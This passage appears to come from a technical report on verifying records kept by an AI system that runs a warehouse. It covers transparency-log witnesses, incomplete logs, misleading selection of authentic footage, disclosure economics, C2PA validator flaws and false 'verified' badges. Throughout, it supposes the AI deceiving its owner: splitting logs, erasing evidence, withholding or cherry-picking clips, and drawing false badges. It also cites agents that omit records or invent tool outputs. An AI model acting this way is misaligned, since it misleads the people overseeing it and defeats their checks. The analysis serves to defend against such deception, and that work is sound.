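Neither proof shows that a record is missing. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the same limit in a service for looking up people's encryption keys, where an inclusion proof establishes that a key is in the log but not that it is the person's latest. Somebody has to read the whole list to find gaps. This is easy for one camera, whose 1,440 hashes a day take up 46 kilobytes.

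### Witnesses against equivocation

Suppose the logistics firm claims insurance for the stolen crates. Its AI system shows the insurer a log that includes clip 872, but shows the owner a log in which the camera was offline at 14:31. Each log has a valid root and can grow for years with valid consistency proofs. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can defeat their auditing methods in this way, so its users have to treat it as a trusted third party.

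Once the system has split the log, it can never merge the two versions without breaking a proof. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, calls such a fork permanent and easily detectable. But somebody has to compare the two roots to detect it, and the owner and the insurer may have no reason to contact each other.

Outside witnesses make that comparison routine. As Valsorda explains, a witness stores the log's latest checkpoint, a signed statement of its size and root. When the log grows, its operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof, and the witness cosigns only if the new log extends the old one. The owner's software then rejects any checkpoint with too few cosignatures. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a single witness can establish that a log is append-only, but reliably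 detecting split views requires a group.

If software requires cosignatures from k of n witnesses, any two accepted checkpoints have at least 2k − n witnesses in common. When two of three are required, at least one witness must have signed both versions of a split log, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If the requirement is only three of ten, the two groups of witnesses need not overlap, so the log can show each group a different version. Valsorda addresses this by giving the log's monitors cosignatures from at least eight of the ten, because any eight must include at least one of any three.

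Valsorda's own key service accepts cosignatures from any two of three witnesses, and its operator, Geomys, runs one of them. Geomys could sign two versions of the log with its own witness and show each version to a different one of the other two. Each version would then have two cosignatures, even though both outside witnesses behaved honestly. Valsorda's statement that a split view requires a colluding quorum is therefore too optimistic for this arrangement. In the warehouse, only witnesses that neither the AI system nor the logistics firm controls should count toward the required number.

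Haber and Stornetta proposed using the record's hash to select witnesses from a public list, so that the operator cannot choose friendly ones. If half the people on the list would cheat and the hash selects 80 witnesses, a forger has to try about 2^80, or 10^24, versions of the record to find one whose witnesses would all cheat.

Cosignatures also need a recent date. Otherwise the system can show the owner a genuine checkpoint from before the theft and hide everything since.

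Public witnesses exist, but the network is young. According to Transparency.dev, there are 15 dedicated devices with custodians around the world, all backed by one team, Google's TrustFabric, which was still preparing its production witness in April 2026.

### Records that never reach the log

Witnesses do not examine what the entries mean. A log with an outside anchor proves that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the system recorded everything or that the first entry was true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

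In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and writes its record. The harness kept a hash chain over that record. They made the harness omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger outside the harness exposed all 28 changes.

The same ledger showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, unintentionally left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when a model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. A hash chain would not have revealed these gaps, because it protects only what has been recorded.

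Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. For example, a warehouse system's log may show no crates leaving on Wednesday either because none left or because 500 left and the system didn't record them. If no independent record differs between the two cases, no method of checking the log can show the owner that the crates stayed. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the system's own entries do not help, because all of them verify in both cases.

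Deletion is easier to notice when a camera records every minute, because the owner knows how many clips to expect. The system then has to explain any missing minute, but the owner may accept a false log entry that reads "camera offline".

Permanence is also a drawback when a false entry is an honest mistake. IPng Networks, which runs certificate logs, found that a software bug had put incorrect data in two entries of one log, both numbered above four million. It retired that log and started another.

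Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The duty starts in December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

### The privacy cost of permanent logs

A public log can contain hashes instead of footage, but a hash does not always hide the data it was made from. If a stock report consists only of an aisle number and a count from 0 to 4,000, anyone can hash all 4,001 possible reports for aisle 7 and see which one matches the logged hash. Adding a long random number to each report before hashing prevents this. The times of the entries can still reveal when a motion-activated camera recorded somebody.

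A worker in the footage may also have a right to have it erased, but nobody can remove an entry from the log. *aiAuthZ* handles this by erasing the stored content, keeping its hash and logging the erasure, so the chain still verifies. The warehouse system could use this procedure to destroy clip 872 while appearing to act legitimately. The log would show that the system erased the clip but not what the clip contained, so someone other than the system should have to approve each erasure.

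C2PA warns that whoever hosts a remote manifest can track the people who retrieve it. Similarly, an AI system that runs the archive can track which clips the owner opens and detect which aisles she never checks. She can prevent this by downloading every clip and watching the ones she wants on her own computer.

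## Misleading selections of authentic media

The warehouse system can mislead the owner without deleting clip 872, which shows the lorry leaving with her crates, by steering her towards other clips. Even if every file it shows her is genuine and carries a valid signature from the right camera, she can still conclude that her crates are in aisle 7. In its document on possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that an image or video can have a valid manifest and still be misinformation.

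### Six ways to mislead with genuine files

The system can leave the signed footage intact and still mislead the owner in at least six ways:

- It can select clips of the three full aisles and none of the five empty ones.
- It can omit the one minute that changes the meaning of the rest, such as the lorry's departure.
- It can reverse the order, so that Wednesday's clip of an empty aisle comes before Monday's clip of the same aisle full. The aisle then seems to have received a delivery.
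- It can crop a picture at the edge of the last full shelf.
- It can write "aisle 7" under a picture of aisle 3.
- It can choose the timing, for instance by putting a clip from before the theft in this morning's report.

The owner can detect some of these tricks by opening the credentials. A time-stamp helps reveal false order and timing, and a thumbnail of the original may show what a crop removed. Selection and omission are harder to detect because the evidence is in files she doesn't see.

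Forensic software has the same difficulty. In *AMMeBa*, a study of fact-checked misinformation, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note that a picture with a false caption typically contains no signs of manipulation, since often nobody has altered it. A fact-checker has to find other claims about the same picture and work out which came first.

### Old footage presented as new

On 4 September 2025, Fox News broadcast a short segment about protests outside an immigration office in Portland, Oregon. ProPublica examined months of the network's coverage and more than 700 clips from social media. It found that the segment presented footage from the city's much larger 2020 protests as new. While the reporter described tear gas on a night "in late June", the segment showed what appears to be a courthouse more than a mile from the immigration office. It then showed a July 2020 video of officers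 pepper-spraying and beating a man. At least two weeks later, Fox noted on its website that the segment mixed footage from both years.

Fox also showed a video of a neighbour shouting at protesters and dated the scene first to 2 September and then to 3 September, although a commentator had posted the video on 29 June. In another broadcast, Fox played a clip of Oregon's governor saying that the city did not need troops, then cut straight to protesters clashing with police. A small box on the screen correctly gave the location of the clash as Illinois, but the order of the clips made the clash look like evidence against the governor's claim.

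The day after the first segment, President Trump said he was considering sending the National Guard to Portland because of something he had seen on television. It is not certain which broadcast he saw. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he later recalled asking the governor, "am I watching things on television that are different from what's happening?"

Signed dates on the old clips would have helped viewers who could check them, but would not have revealed the quiet evenings that the broadcasts left out. Late on 3 September, for example, a police email described about 20 people "hanging around" outside the office.

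Misleading reuse can be as simple as adding a false caption. A post on 22 June 2025 described a protest video as a reaction to the American attack on Iran, but PolitiFact found that the video had already been uploaded on 14 June. Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) traces a clip said to show an attack on Tel Aviv to a warehouse fire in China in 2015. People had already shared the same clip with false captions in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in October 2024.

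### How common false context is

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed about 152,000 notes that X users wrote to correct misleading pictures and videos. It sorted the posts with keywords and an AI model, whose labels agreed with manual checks in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the category. *Ballistic Fakes*, a study by the Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL), covers the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported its main figures.

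Other counts come from fact-checkers' own work. Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* (2026), an AFP article, gives AFP's figures for the 2026 war in the Middle East. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* gives an Indian team's figures for the same war. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) publishes monthly counts, including EDMO (2026) for December 2025 and *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) for June 2026.

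| Source | Material | Genuine media in a false context | AI-made media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Pictures on X, 2021 to January 2026 | 60.2% | 16.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Videos on X, 2021 to January 2026 | 75.6% | 12.8% |
| ISOC-IL | 592 fact-checks, June 2025 war | Over 70% | About 20% |
| EDMO | 1,605 fact-checks, December 2025 | – | 16% |
| Full Fact | Widely shared posts, March 2026 | At least 15 videos | 8 images |
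| The Quint | One team's fact-checks, March 2026 | – | Nearly 50% |
| Oman Observer | Over 500 AFP fact-checks, to April 2026 | – | 20% to 25% |
| EDMO | 1,361 fact-checks, June 2026 | – | 15% |

The rows are not directly comparable. EDMO's totals, for example, include false stories that involve no pictures. Still, genuine media in a false context outnumber AI-made media in every row with figures for both.

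The gap between misused authentic media and AI-made media may be closing. Chrysidis and colleagues found steady growth in AI-made material, especially video, and The Quint's team saw fewer old clips than in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Sources disagree about the June 2025 war. The headline of EDMO's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 49 is out* says that AI-generated content led the false news about it, while ISOC-IL found AI in only about a fifth of cases. They could both be right if AI-made fakes were fewer but spread further. On X, AI-made pictures were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of misleading picture posts as among all such posts.

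None of these collections is a random sample of misinformation, because fact-checkers tend to pick popular claims that they can settle. A claim about an old clip is easy to settle once somebody finds the original. A series of genuine clips that leaves out one important minute would rarely be counted, so these collections probably understate how often people mislead by omission.

### Fifty clean clips out of a hundred

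Suppose the warehouse has 100 inspection clips, of which 5 show a fault such as a cracked beam. The owner sees 50 clips, all clean. If somebody chose the 50 at random, all five faulty clips must have ended up among the 50 she did not see. The probability of this is

(50 · 49 · 48 · 47 · 46) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96) ≈ 0.028.

If no clip showed a fault, she would certainly see 50 clean ones. Seeing 50 clean clips is therefore about 36 times as likely if there are no faults as if there are five. If she started with even odds between these two possibilities, she can now be 97% confident that there are no faults.

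A selector who avoids faulty clips will produce 50 clean ones in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and her confidence should stay at 50%. Even a modest suspicion matters. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the system avoids faults, the probability of 50 clean clips from the faulty building becomes

0.1 + 0.9 · 0.028 ≈ 0.125,

so the ratio drops from 36 to 8 and her confidence from 97% to 89%.

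The system can supply 95 clean clips before it has to show a fault, so asking for more clips does not help until she asks for nearly all of them. The selection may also be just as misleading by accident, for example if the system picks sharp, well-lit clips and beams tend to crack in a dark corner.

### When silence gives the system away

An owner who knows that the system is withholding information can draw conclusions from that fact. Suppose the system has a signed count of her crates, which it can show or withhold but cannot forge. Every count from 0 to 4,000 is equally likely, and she knows that the system's goal is for her to believe the count is high.

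If she takes silence to mean an average count of 2,000, the system will show every count above 2,000. Silence then means a count below 2,000, so she should lower her estimate to 1,000. The system will then show every count above 1,000, which lowers her estimate again. This continues until she takes silence to mean zero and the system does best by showing every count above zero.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied this reasoning to a salesman, whose buyers expect any information he withholds to be unfavourable to his product. The economist Sanford Grossman made a similar argument in the same year. It depends on several premises:

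- The owner knows that the system has the record.
- The system cannot forge the record.
- Showing it costs the system little or nothing.
- She knows what the system wants her to believe.
- She treats silence with suspicion, and the system expects her to.

Signatures support the premise about forgery, as long as the system cannot obtain false ones. An AI system also needs almost no resources to send a clip. The other premises are weaker, because the owner may not know what the system is trying to achieve, and a system that withholds clips by mistake isn't trying to persuade her of anything.

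The inference that an omission hides unfavorable evidence is weakest when the viewer does not know which records exist. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller keeps quiet about low quality, and buyers cannot tell whether the silence means low quality or an inconclusive test.

The same problem arises with the crates. Suppose the cameras fail on a quarter of days, leaving no count. The system can then hide every count below 1,333, a third of the maximum. The average stock on the days when the cameras fail is 2,000. On another quarter of days, the system hides a count between 0 and 1,333, with an average of 667. The average over all the days without a reported count is 1,333, so this is the owner's best estimate whenever she sees no count. Even though she reasons perfectly, the system has no reason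 to reveal a lower count.

In general, if the cameras fail with probability q, the system can hide counts below

√q / (1 + √q)

of the maximum. A failure rate of only 1% lets it hide the lowest 9% of counts, including an empty warehouse.

She may also not know how many clips there are. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a sender whose audience cannot verify whether data are missing or how much the sender saw. An approximately optimal strategy for the sender is to claim a better state than the true one and show the mix of evidence that the claimed state would normally produce. In the example, the true fault rate is 5%. If well-run warehouses have faults in 2% of their clips, a system using this strategy would show 49 clean clips and one faulty one, which look more natural than 50 clean ones.

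This uncertainty is also a problem for an honest system. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender that can prove each result but cannot prove that it has disclosed everything. The owner likewise cannot rule out missing records by checking the ones she has, as with an incomplete log.

People are often less suspicious than the theory requires. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious about whatever was left out, particularly if only one attribute was disclosed, but receivers did not. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and the theory's main qualitative predictions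 held. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) cites that experiment and an earlier one to support the view that people correct too little for selection.

### Bayesian persuasion

The system can influence the owner even if it reports every result and she knows exactly how it obtained them. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows this with a model in which a sender chooses what kind of test to run and a receiver sees both the test's design and its result.

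Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the building is sound, and will renew the lease if that chance reaches 50%. A thorough inspection would find the truth, so she would renew 30% of the time. The system wants her to renew, and it decides which beams the cameras inspect. It chooses a route on which a sound building always passes and a defective one passes with probability 3/7. The building then passes with probability

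0.3 + 0.7 · 3/7 = 0.6.

After a pass, the chance that the building is sound is 0.3/0.6, or 50%, so she renews. The system has raised the renewal rate from 30% to 60% without forging or hiding anything.

This effect is limited because the owner's beliefs after the possible results must average out to her original belief, here 0.6 · 50% + 0.4 · 0% = 30%. If she starts with confidence p and agrees only at a higher confidence t, no test can make her agree more than p/t of the time. She can resist by demanding stronger evidence. If she required 90% confidence, the system could raise the renewal rate only to 33%.

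The result changes if the system can repeat the test in secret. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies a sender who can run further experiments and decide which of them to reveal. For example, if the system inspects a defective building along up to three different routes, each with an independent 3/7 chance of a pass, at least one inspection succeeds with probability

1 − (4/7)³ ≈ 0.81.

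An owner who sees one pass but knows about the hidden attempts should put the chance that the building is sound at only 35% and refuse to renew. If she believes there was only one attempt, she renews. Hiding attempts therefore helps the system only if she underestimates how many there were.

### Feeds and summaries

Software that ranks or summarises material makes selections like these constantly, usually without anyone intending to deceive. Forty cameras recording one-minute clips produce 57,600 clips a day, and a morning summary might show ten of them.

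In the AFP article, Constance de Saint Laurent of Maynooth University says that social media platforms "act as editors through what they decide to show to their users". This is expert judgment, not a measurement. Cao and Sun cite a 2022 analysis by Mohseni and others showing how a journalist's selection of true observations can distort the beliefs of people who do not correct for it. Reporting mostly unusual events can do this, as can giving equal space to both sides of a fixed neutral point.

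AI agents also select their own results. In the InnovationEval case, for example, agents submitted only their best ones. Suppose near-identical experiments score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 due to chance. The best of 20 will score about 79 on average. The agent did obtain that score, but anyone who takes it for a typical result will overestimate the method by about nine points.

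An AI system can also give genuine footage a false caption. Full Fact reports that the chatbot Grok wrongly identified video of a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. Grok mislabelled the footage rather than selecting it misleadingly, but a content credential on the original video would have remained valid.

These cases do not measure how much a summary changes readers' beliefs, but readers may treat a summary as a fair sample, much as the receivers in the laboratory paid too little attention to what was missing.

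### Samples chosen by the owner

The owner can draw the clips at random herself so that the system doesn't choose her evidence. If 5 of 100 clips show a fault, a random sample of 10 has a 58% chance of missing all five. That chance falls to 32% with a sample of 20 and 4.6% with a sample of 45.

A much smaller share of the clips needs to be checked in a large archive. If 5% of clips have faults, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the archive holds 1,440 clips or a million. The same calculation applies to auditing a watermark detector.

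The system must commit to its clips, for example by sending her a root hash of the archive, before she draws the numbers with dice or on her own phone. Otherwise it could replace the faulty clips once it knew which ones she wanted. She should also investigate any clip in the sample that the system cannot produce, because "camera offline" would otherwise be an easy excuse.

Random sampling is good at finding common faults but poor at finding single events. A sample of 59 from a day's 1,440 clips has a 4% chance of including clip 872. To have a 95% chance of finding it, a reviewer would have to watch 95% of the clips.

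With access to the whole archive, she can follow up a particular suspicion, such as an unexplained lorry at 14:31. But 40 cameras produce 960 hours of video a day, which would take 120 people eight hours each to watch. She would need software to search the archive, and that software would also select what she sees. If it comes from the same supplier as the warehouse system, it may miss the same things.

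An open archive discourages misleading selections because somebody may check them later. ProPublica could compare Fox's coverage with hundreds of other clips because protesters, counterprotesters and others had posted them.

### Rival advocates and registered slots

The owner could also invite someone with the opposite interest to choose evidence. The logistics firm, for instance, wants to show a well-run warehouse, while an insurer has reason to look for faults. But giving both sides equal space can also mislead.

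Cao and Sun give an example with two opposed advocates. A fifth of the observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only nines, the other shows only fours, and each fills half of the display, the average on display is 6.5, because the rare nines get as much space as the common fours.

Their remedy is to assign each observation a slot before anyone knows its value. An advocate may leave a slot empty, but cannot give the space to another observation. With equal numbers of slots, the advocate who wants a high average fills only a fifth of them, while the other fills four fifths. The display then contains 20% nines and 80% fours, and its average is 5. The result c is the value at which the two sides' pressures balance:

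1/5 · (9 − c) = 4/5 · (c − 4), so c = 5.

This calculation assumes that there are many observations and that both advocates draw on the same kind of evidence. Even then, the displayed average is less precise than the average of all the observations. If the advocates can move unused space to their favourite items, the result depends only on the most extreme possible values and on how the space is divided.

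The model also assumes that each advocate has its own evidence, which neither can alter. If the warehouse system holds every recording, the insurer has no recordings to present unless it gets access to the archive or installs its own camera. A second AI system is not necessarily a rival, because it may have the same supplier and the same reason to report good news.

Letting one side attack the other's omissions does not always help. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which a cross-examiner tries to show that the opponent withheld relevant information. In their model, cross-examination without appropriate safeguards makes the court's decisions worse.

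Registered slots can be useful even without a rival. The owner's contract could require the morning report to show one uncropped clip from every aisle, in the order recorded, with the camera's signed time and number instead of the system's own caption. A missing clip would then leave a visible gap. The owner's phone should choose the clip times at random after the footage has been recorded. If the system has the times in advance, it can have its forklifts fill aisle 7 at half past eight, ready for a nine o'clock clip.

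Such a rule covers only the places and events the owner thought of when she wrote it. Clip 872 shows the loading bay, so a rule that lists only the aisles would not require the system to include it.

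## Viewers and validators that display false "verified" badges

Suppose the owner's contract also covers the loading bay, and every clip in the morning report has a green "verified" badge beside it. The badge can be false for four reasons:

- The validator examines the right file and gets the wrong result.
- The validator gets the right result, but another program changes it before it reaches the dashboard.
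- The dashboard draws the badge although no validator has checked the file.
- The validator checks the file correctly, but the screen shows different pixels.

The user sees the same badge in all four failures. A validator can make mistakes that the AI system did not cause. The other three failures happen in or around the dashboard, which the AI system runs, so the system can cause them deliberately or through a bug.

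### The UMBC analysis of C2PA

The most thorough study of validator errors comes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). The team included Neal Krawetz, a forensics specialist who has examined C2PA since 2021, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. Golaszewski and colleagues studied version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, version 0.1 of its conformance programme, some validators and Google's Pixel 10. They also modelled the core protocols with CPSA, a program that finds the essentially different ways a protocol can run when an attacker interferes with its messages.

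The researchers judged C2PA against five goals. The specification claims two of them: that validators detect changes to the credential, and to the parts of the file covered by the hash. The researchers added three they consider essential: the signer and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, conforming validators should agree with each other, and validators should detect a change to any part of the file. They concluded that C2PA fails all five.

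This verdict is harsher than the formal models alone support. In those models, signers and validators agree on a claim's assertions. In the abstract of their February 2026 talk, Golaszewski and Krawetz still credited C2PA with making changes to assertions detectable. The failure on all five goals depends on revocation, because a thief whose stolen key still works after it is revoked can sign anything.

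C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. To check a certificate, a validator has to query the certificate authority about it, which reveals to the authority that someone is examining a file signed with that certificate. A Pixel uses each key only once, so the query identifies a single photograph. C2PA forbids the older method, in which the validator downloads a list of all revoked certificates and checks the certificate against it. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this method protects privacy better because the authority never learns which certificate the validator checked.

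A validator that doesn't check whether a certificate has been revoked can report a forged image's signature as valid. Months after Nikon's certificates were revoked, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature on one of Horshack's forgeries as valid, while the validator Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so even Verifieddit's users did not learn why the signature was invalid. According to PetaPixel, Horshack asked the maintainers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make it check for revocation by default. heise's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* says that C2PA probably has no plan for a global recall of certificates, and suggests that member companies examine each other's new firmware before release.

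Validators also gave conflicting results about whether AI had generated a picture. The researchers attribute such contradictions partly to claims that don't record which version of the standard they follow, and partly to rules that let validators ignore malformed fields. In *More C2PA* (2025), the software developer Tim Bray opened one photograph with two browser extensions, which displayed the same credential differently. Three months later, in *C2PA Investigations* (2025), he found that two displays offered little detail and that the "inspect" button on both led to an Adobe page that was broken at the time.

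### Replaceable time-stamps and expired credentials

The formal models also exposed a weakness in time-stamps. The time-stamp protects the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the time-stamp, so anyone can replace it. Validators then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original.

This makes old footage easier to replay. Without the camera's key, the warehouse system can replace the original time-stamp on Tuesday's clip with a genuine one from Thursday and leave the camera's signature intact. An honest time-stamping service will not backdate a time-stamp, so the method can only make a file look newer than it is.

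C2PA includes this attack in its list of threats. It suggests signing the content again together with its original time-stamp, or depositing a copy somewhere that publicly records the date. Golaszewski and colleagues would put the time in a signed assertion. In the warehouse, the camera would have to make that assertion, because a system that can write its own assertions can choose the dates in them.

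The GPS position in the Pixel 10 Pro's photographs, which the hash does not cover, is just as easy to replace. The researchers also found that the Pixel 10's first software version left the camera's ordinary metadata out of its claims, although the phone complied with the specification.

Authentic files can also fail validation. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA says people can validate manifests indefinitely, even after a certificate expires, but that depends on a usable time-stamp, which the Arizona picture presumably lacked.

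The researchers found that the conformance programme defines no security requirements for validators. Young and colleagues describe the programme as a transparent assurance process for the whole industry. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a programme can publish who has met its requirements even if those requirements don't cover revocation.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, published in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the team's suggestions, but the researchers' summary does not list them. Young and colleagues describe one improvement in version 2.3, certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is. Version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of the team's concerns, so revocation checks are still optional and time-stamps can still be replaced.

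Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This is good advice wherever a validator's result alone would decide the matter, but it is less convincing for an investigator who forces a revocation check and has separate evidence of the date, because these precautions avoid the two most serious flaws.

### Correct results changed before display

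A validator returns a short result, such as "trusted", which the dashboard turns into a badge. Young and colleagues warn that a malicious actor on the same computer can intercept and change the result of a properly working validator. On most devices other than phones, an administrator can replace or alter any program, including the one that receives the result.

C2PA recommends that programs encrypt messages carrying validation results, verify each other's identity and give every message a unique identifier. The identifier stops an intruder from capturing a "trusted" result and resending it later. None of this helps if the AI system runs the receiving program, because that program has to decrypt the message to use it.

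Young and colleagues think a secure validator could be built on a personal device with existing technology. They see little danger in letting any program use it, because owners who misused it would only "be attacking themselves". This assumes that the person who administers the computer also reads the result. In the warehouse, the AI system administers the dashboard and the owner reads it, so tampering by the system would deceive her.

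### Badges without a check

Anyone who can draw on the screen can draw a badge. C2PA's list of interface threats mostly concerns outsiders who use the text and pictures in a credential to mislead the users of an honest viewer:

- A text field may contain JavaScript. If a badly written web page runs it as code, the forger can display a false signer.
- Special characters, such as line breaks, may cut off the rest of the record.
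- A name may contain letters from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a".
- A thumbnail or icon may show a padlock or the words "Verified by".

A forger needs a way to sign arbitrary text, but a homemade certificate is enough if the viewer displays credentials from unknown issuers. C2PA advises viewers to display the signed text only as plain text and to block scripts.

Another of C2PA's examples uses a genuine credential. Some organisations sign every image on their website, including invisible single-pixel tracking images. A forger can add one of these to a false picture as an ingredient. The picture's history then leads back to the organisation, and a reader who cannot see the pixel may take the forgery for a lightly edited version of a trusted photograph.

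Viewers that aren't malicious can also add misleading symbols. Adobe's Verify tool apparently once displayed Leica's red logo whenever a credential contained the name "Leica", even if the certificate was home-made.

An AI system that runs the viewer can draw a false badge directly, without these tricks. It may also do so by mistake. A language model writing the morning report may add "credentials verified" because similar reports contain that phrase, or because the validator returned an empty result. In the experiments on failed tools, agents often made up a value when they got nothing back from a tool.

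### Pixels that differ from the checked file

A validator hashes the bytes of a file, but people look at pixels that other software has computed from those bytes. In the simplest mismatch, a dashboard validates the full-size original but, to save time, displays a small preview from another folder. Unless the software compares the two files, the preview can show anything.

Even with a single file, the display software may add detail. A generative upscaler, like a camera's generative zoom, can produce a sharp but wrong digit on a crate. The camera can record the enhancement in its manifest, but an upscaler in the display runs after the last signature, so the credential contains no trace of it.

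Translation software can replace the words in a picture of a delivery note with English ones in a matching typeface. If it turns "400 crates" into "4,000 crates", the error looks like part of the printed note, and the original file still validates.

Augmented-reality glasses extend the problem to things that the owner sees in person. If she visits aisle 7 wearing glasses that the warehouse system controls, the system could draw crates on the empty shelves. Transparent glasses can add light to a scene but cannot easily hide an object. A headset that shows its wearer a camera picture can both add objects and hide them.

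When an AI model draws the entire interface, the badge is no longer separate from the picture. The same model generates the picture, the green tick and the "check again" button, so pressing the button may only make it draw another tick. A more reliable viewer would validate the same copy of the file that it displays, and show it at full resolution with enhancement switched off. Users would still have to trust the viewer to do this.

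### How people respond to false and missing signs

Early research on phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website, gives little reason to expect people to notice a false badge. Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, in *Why Phishing Works*, showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fraudulent. The 23% who did not look at the browser's address bar or security indicators chose wrongly 40% of the time. The best fake fooled 90% of participants, according to The Register's *Phishing with Rachna Dhamija* (2006).

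Missing signs rarely alarm people either. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked people to log in to a bank's website and removed its security signs one by one. Nobody withheld a password when the signs of an encrypted connection disappeared. The bank normally showed each customer a personal picture to prove that the site was genuine. When the researchers removed it, 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

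A later experiment, *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, varied how used participants were to such pictures, how much they were paid and how strongly the researchers had drawn their attention to security, but none of this changed how well the pictures worked. By contrast, irrelevant signs can be persuasive. *Deceit and Deception* found that endorsement logos made websites seem more authentic even when their addresses were deceptive.

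The missing badge is even less noticeable for content credentials, because few pictures have them. In a July 2026 count, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%).

Recent experiments show that credential labels affect how much people trust a news source. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Participants rated their trust in each news source from 1 to 7. Without a label, the average was about 3.9. A logo alone raised it by 0.13, a label with the picture's source and date by 0.29, and a full label with a verification statement by 0.50. In the United States, the logo alone had no effect.

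The labels were mock-ups. The researchers made up any details that were unavailable and used the same placeholder text for the edits to every picture. Participants could not verify anything, although Trattner and colleagues present the result as evidence for verifiable provenance. The experiment is better evidence that a label increases trust even with no check behind it, and a dishonest dashboard depends on that effect.

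People also misread what the label covers. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues tested a C2PA label and two versions of a graded "trust score" on 202 people, some of whom saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 44% thought it rated the article, although it described only the picture. All three labels increased trust in the article, but none significantly increased trust in the picture. Only 4% of those who saw the C2PA label opened the explanation.

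The 44% figure probably understates the confusion. The researchers also accepted "how trustworthy the image is" and "how much of the picture is real/fake" as correct answers, although C2PA says that credentials do not judge whether content is true.

A false warning can do as much harm as a false badge. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues had 595 people in the United States and Britain rate posts in an imitation of Twitter, first without provenance information and then with it. An "invalid" label made an authentic news picture seem less trustworthy and less accurate. Labels for incomplete provenance also lowered ratings, even though a record can be incomplete for innocent reasons. Officials in Arizona could therefore lose credibility over a genuine picture just because its credential had expired.

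Warnings also affect the files around them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that when only some items have a warning, people find the others more credible, even after the researchers explain how the labelling works. The warehouse system could exploit this by flagging one harmless clip as "unverified", which would make the false clips beside it seem more credible.

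### Trusting Trust and diverse double-compiling

The owner can't confirm that the dashboard draws a badge only after a successful check just by hiring a programmer to read its source code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler translates source code into machine code before a computer runs it, and the compiler is itself a program that an earlier compiler translated.

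Thompson's attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler recognises the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password to the machine code.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. Whenever the compiler recognises its own source code, it adds both rules to the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and restores the original source code.

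Nobody can now find the attack by reading source code, because neither program's source contains it. The rules remain in the compiler's machine code, and the compiler inserts them into each new version of itself that it compiles. In the warehouse, the first rule could make the compiler detect the dashboard's source code and add instructions to draw a "verified" badge for every clip.

The programmer David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that S is the compiler's clean source code, A is the suspect machine code supposedly made by compiling S with itself, and T is an independent compiler. The test proceeds as follows:

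1. Compile S with T. The result, B, has different bytes from A because T translates differently, but it should behave as S prescribes.
2. Compile S with B to get C.
3. Compare C with A.

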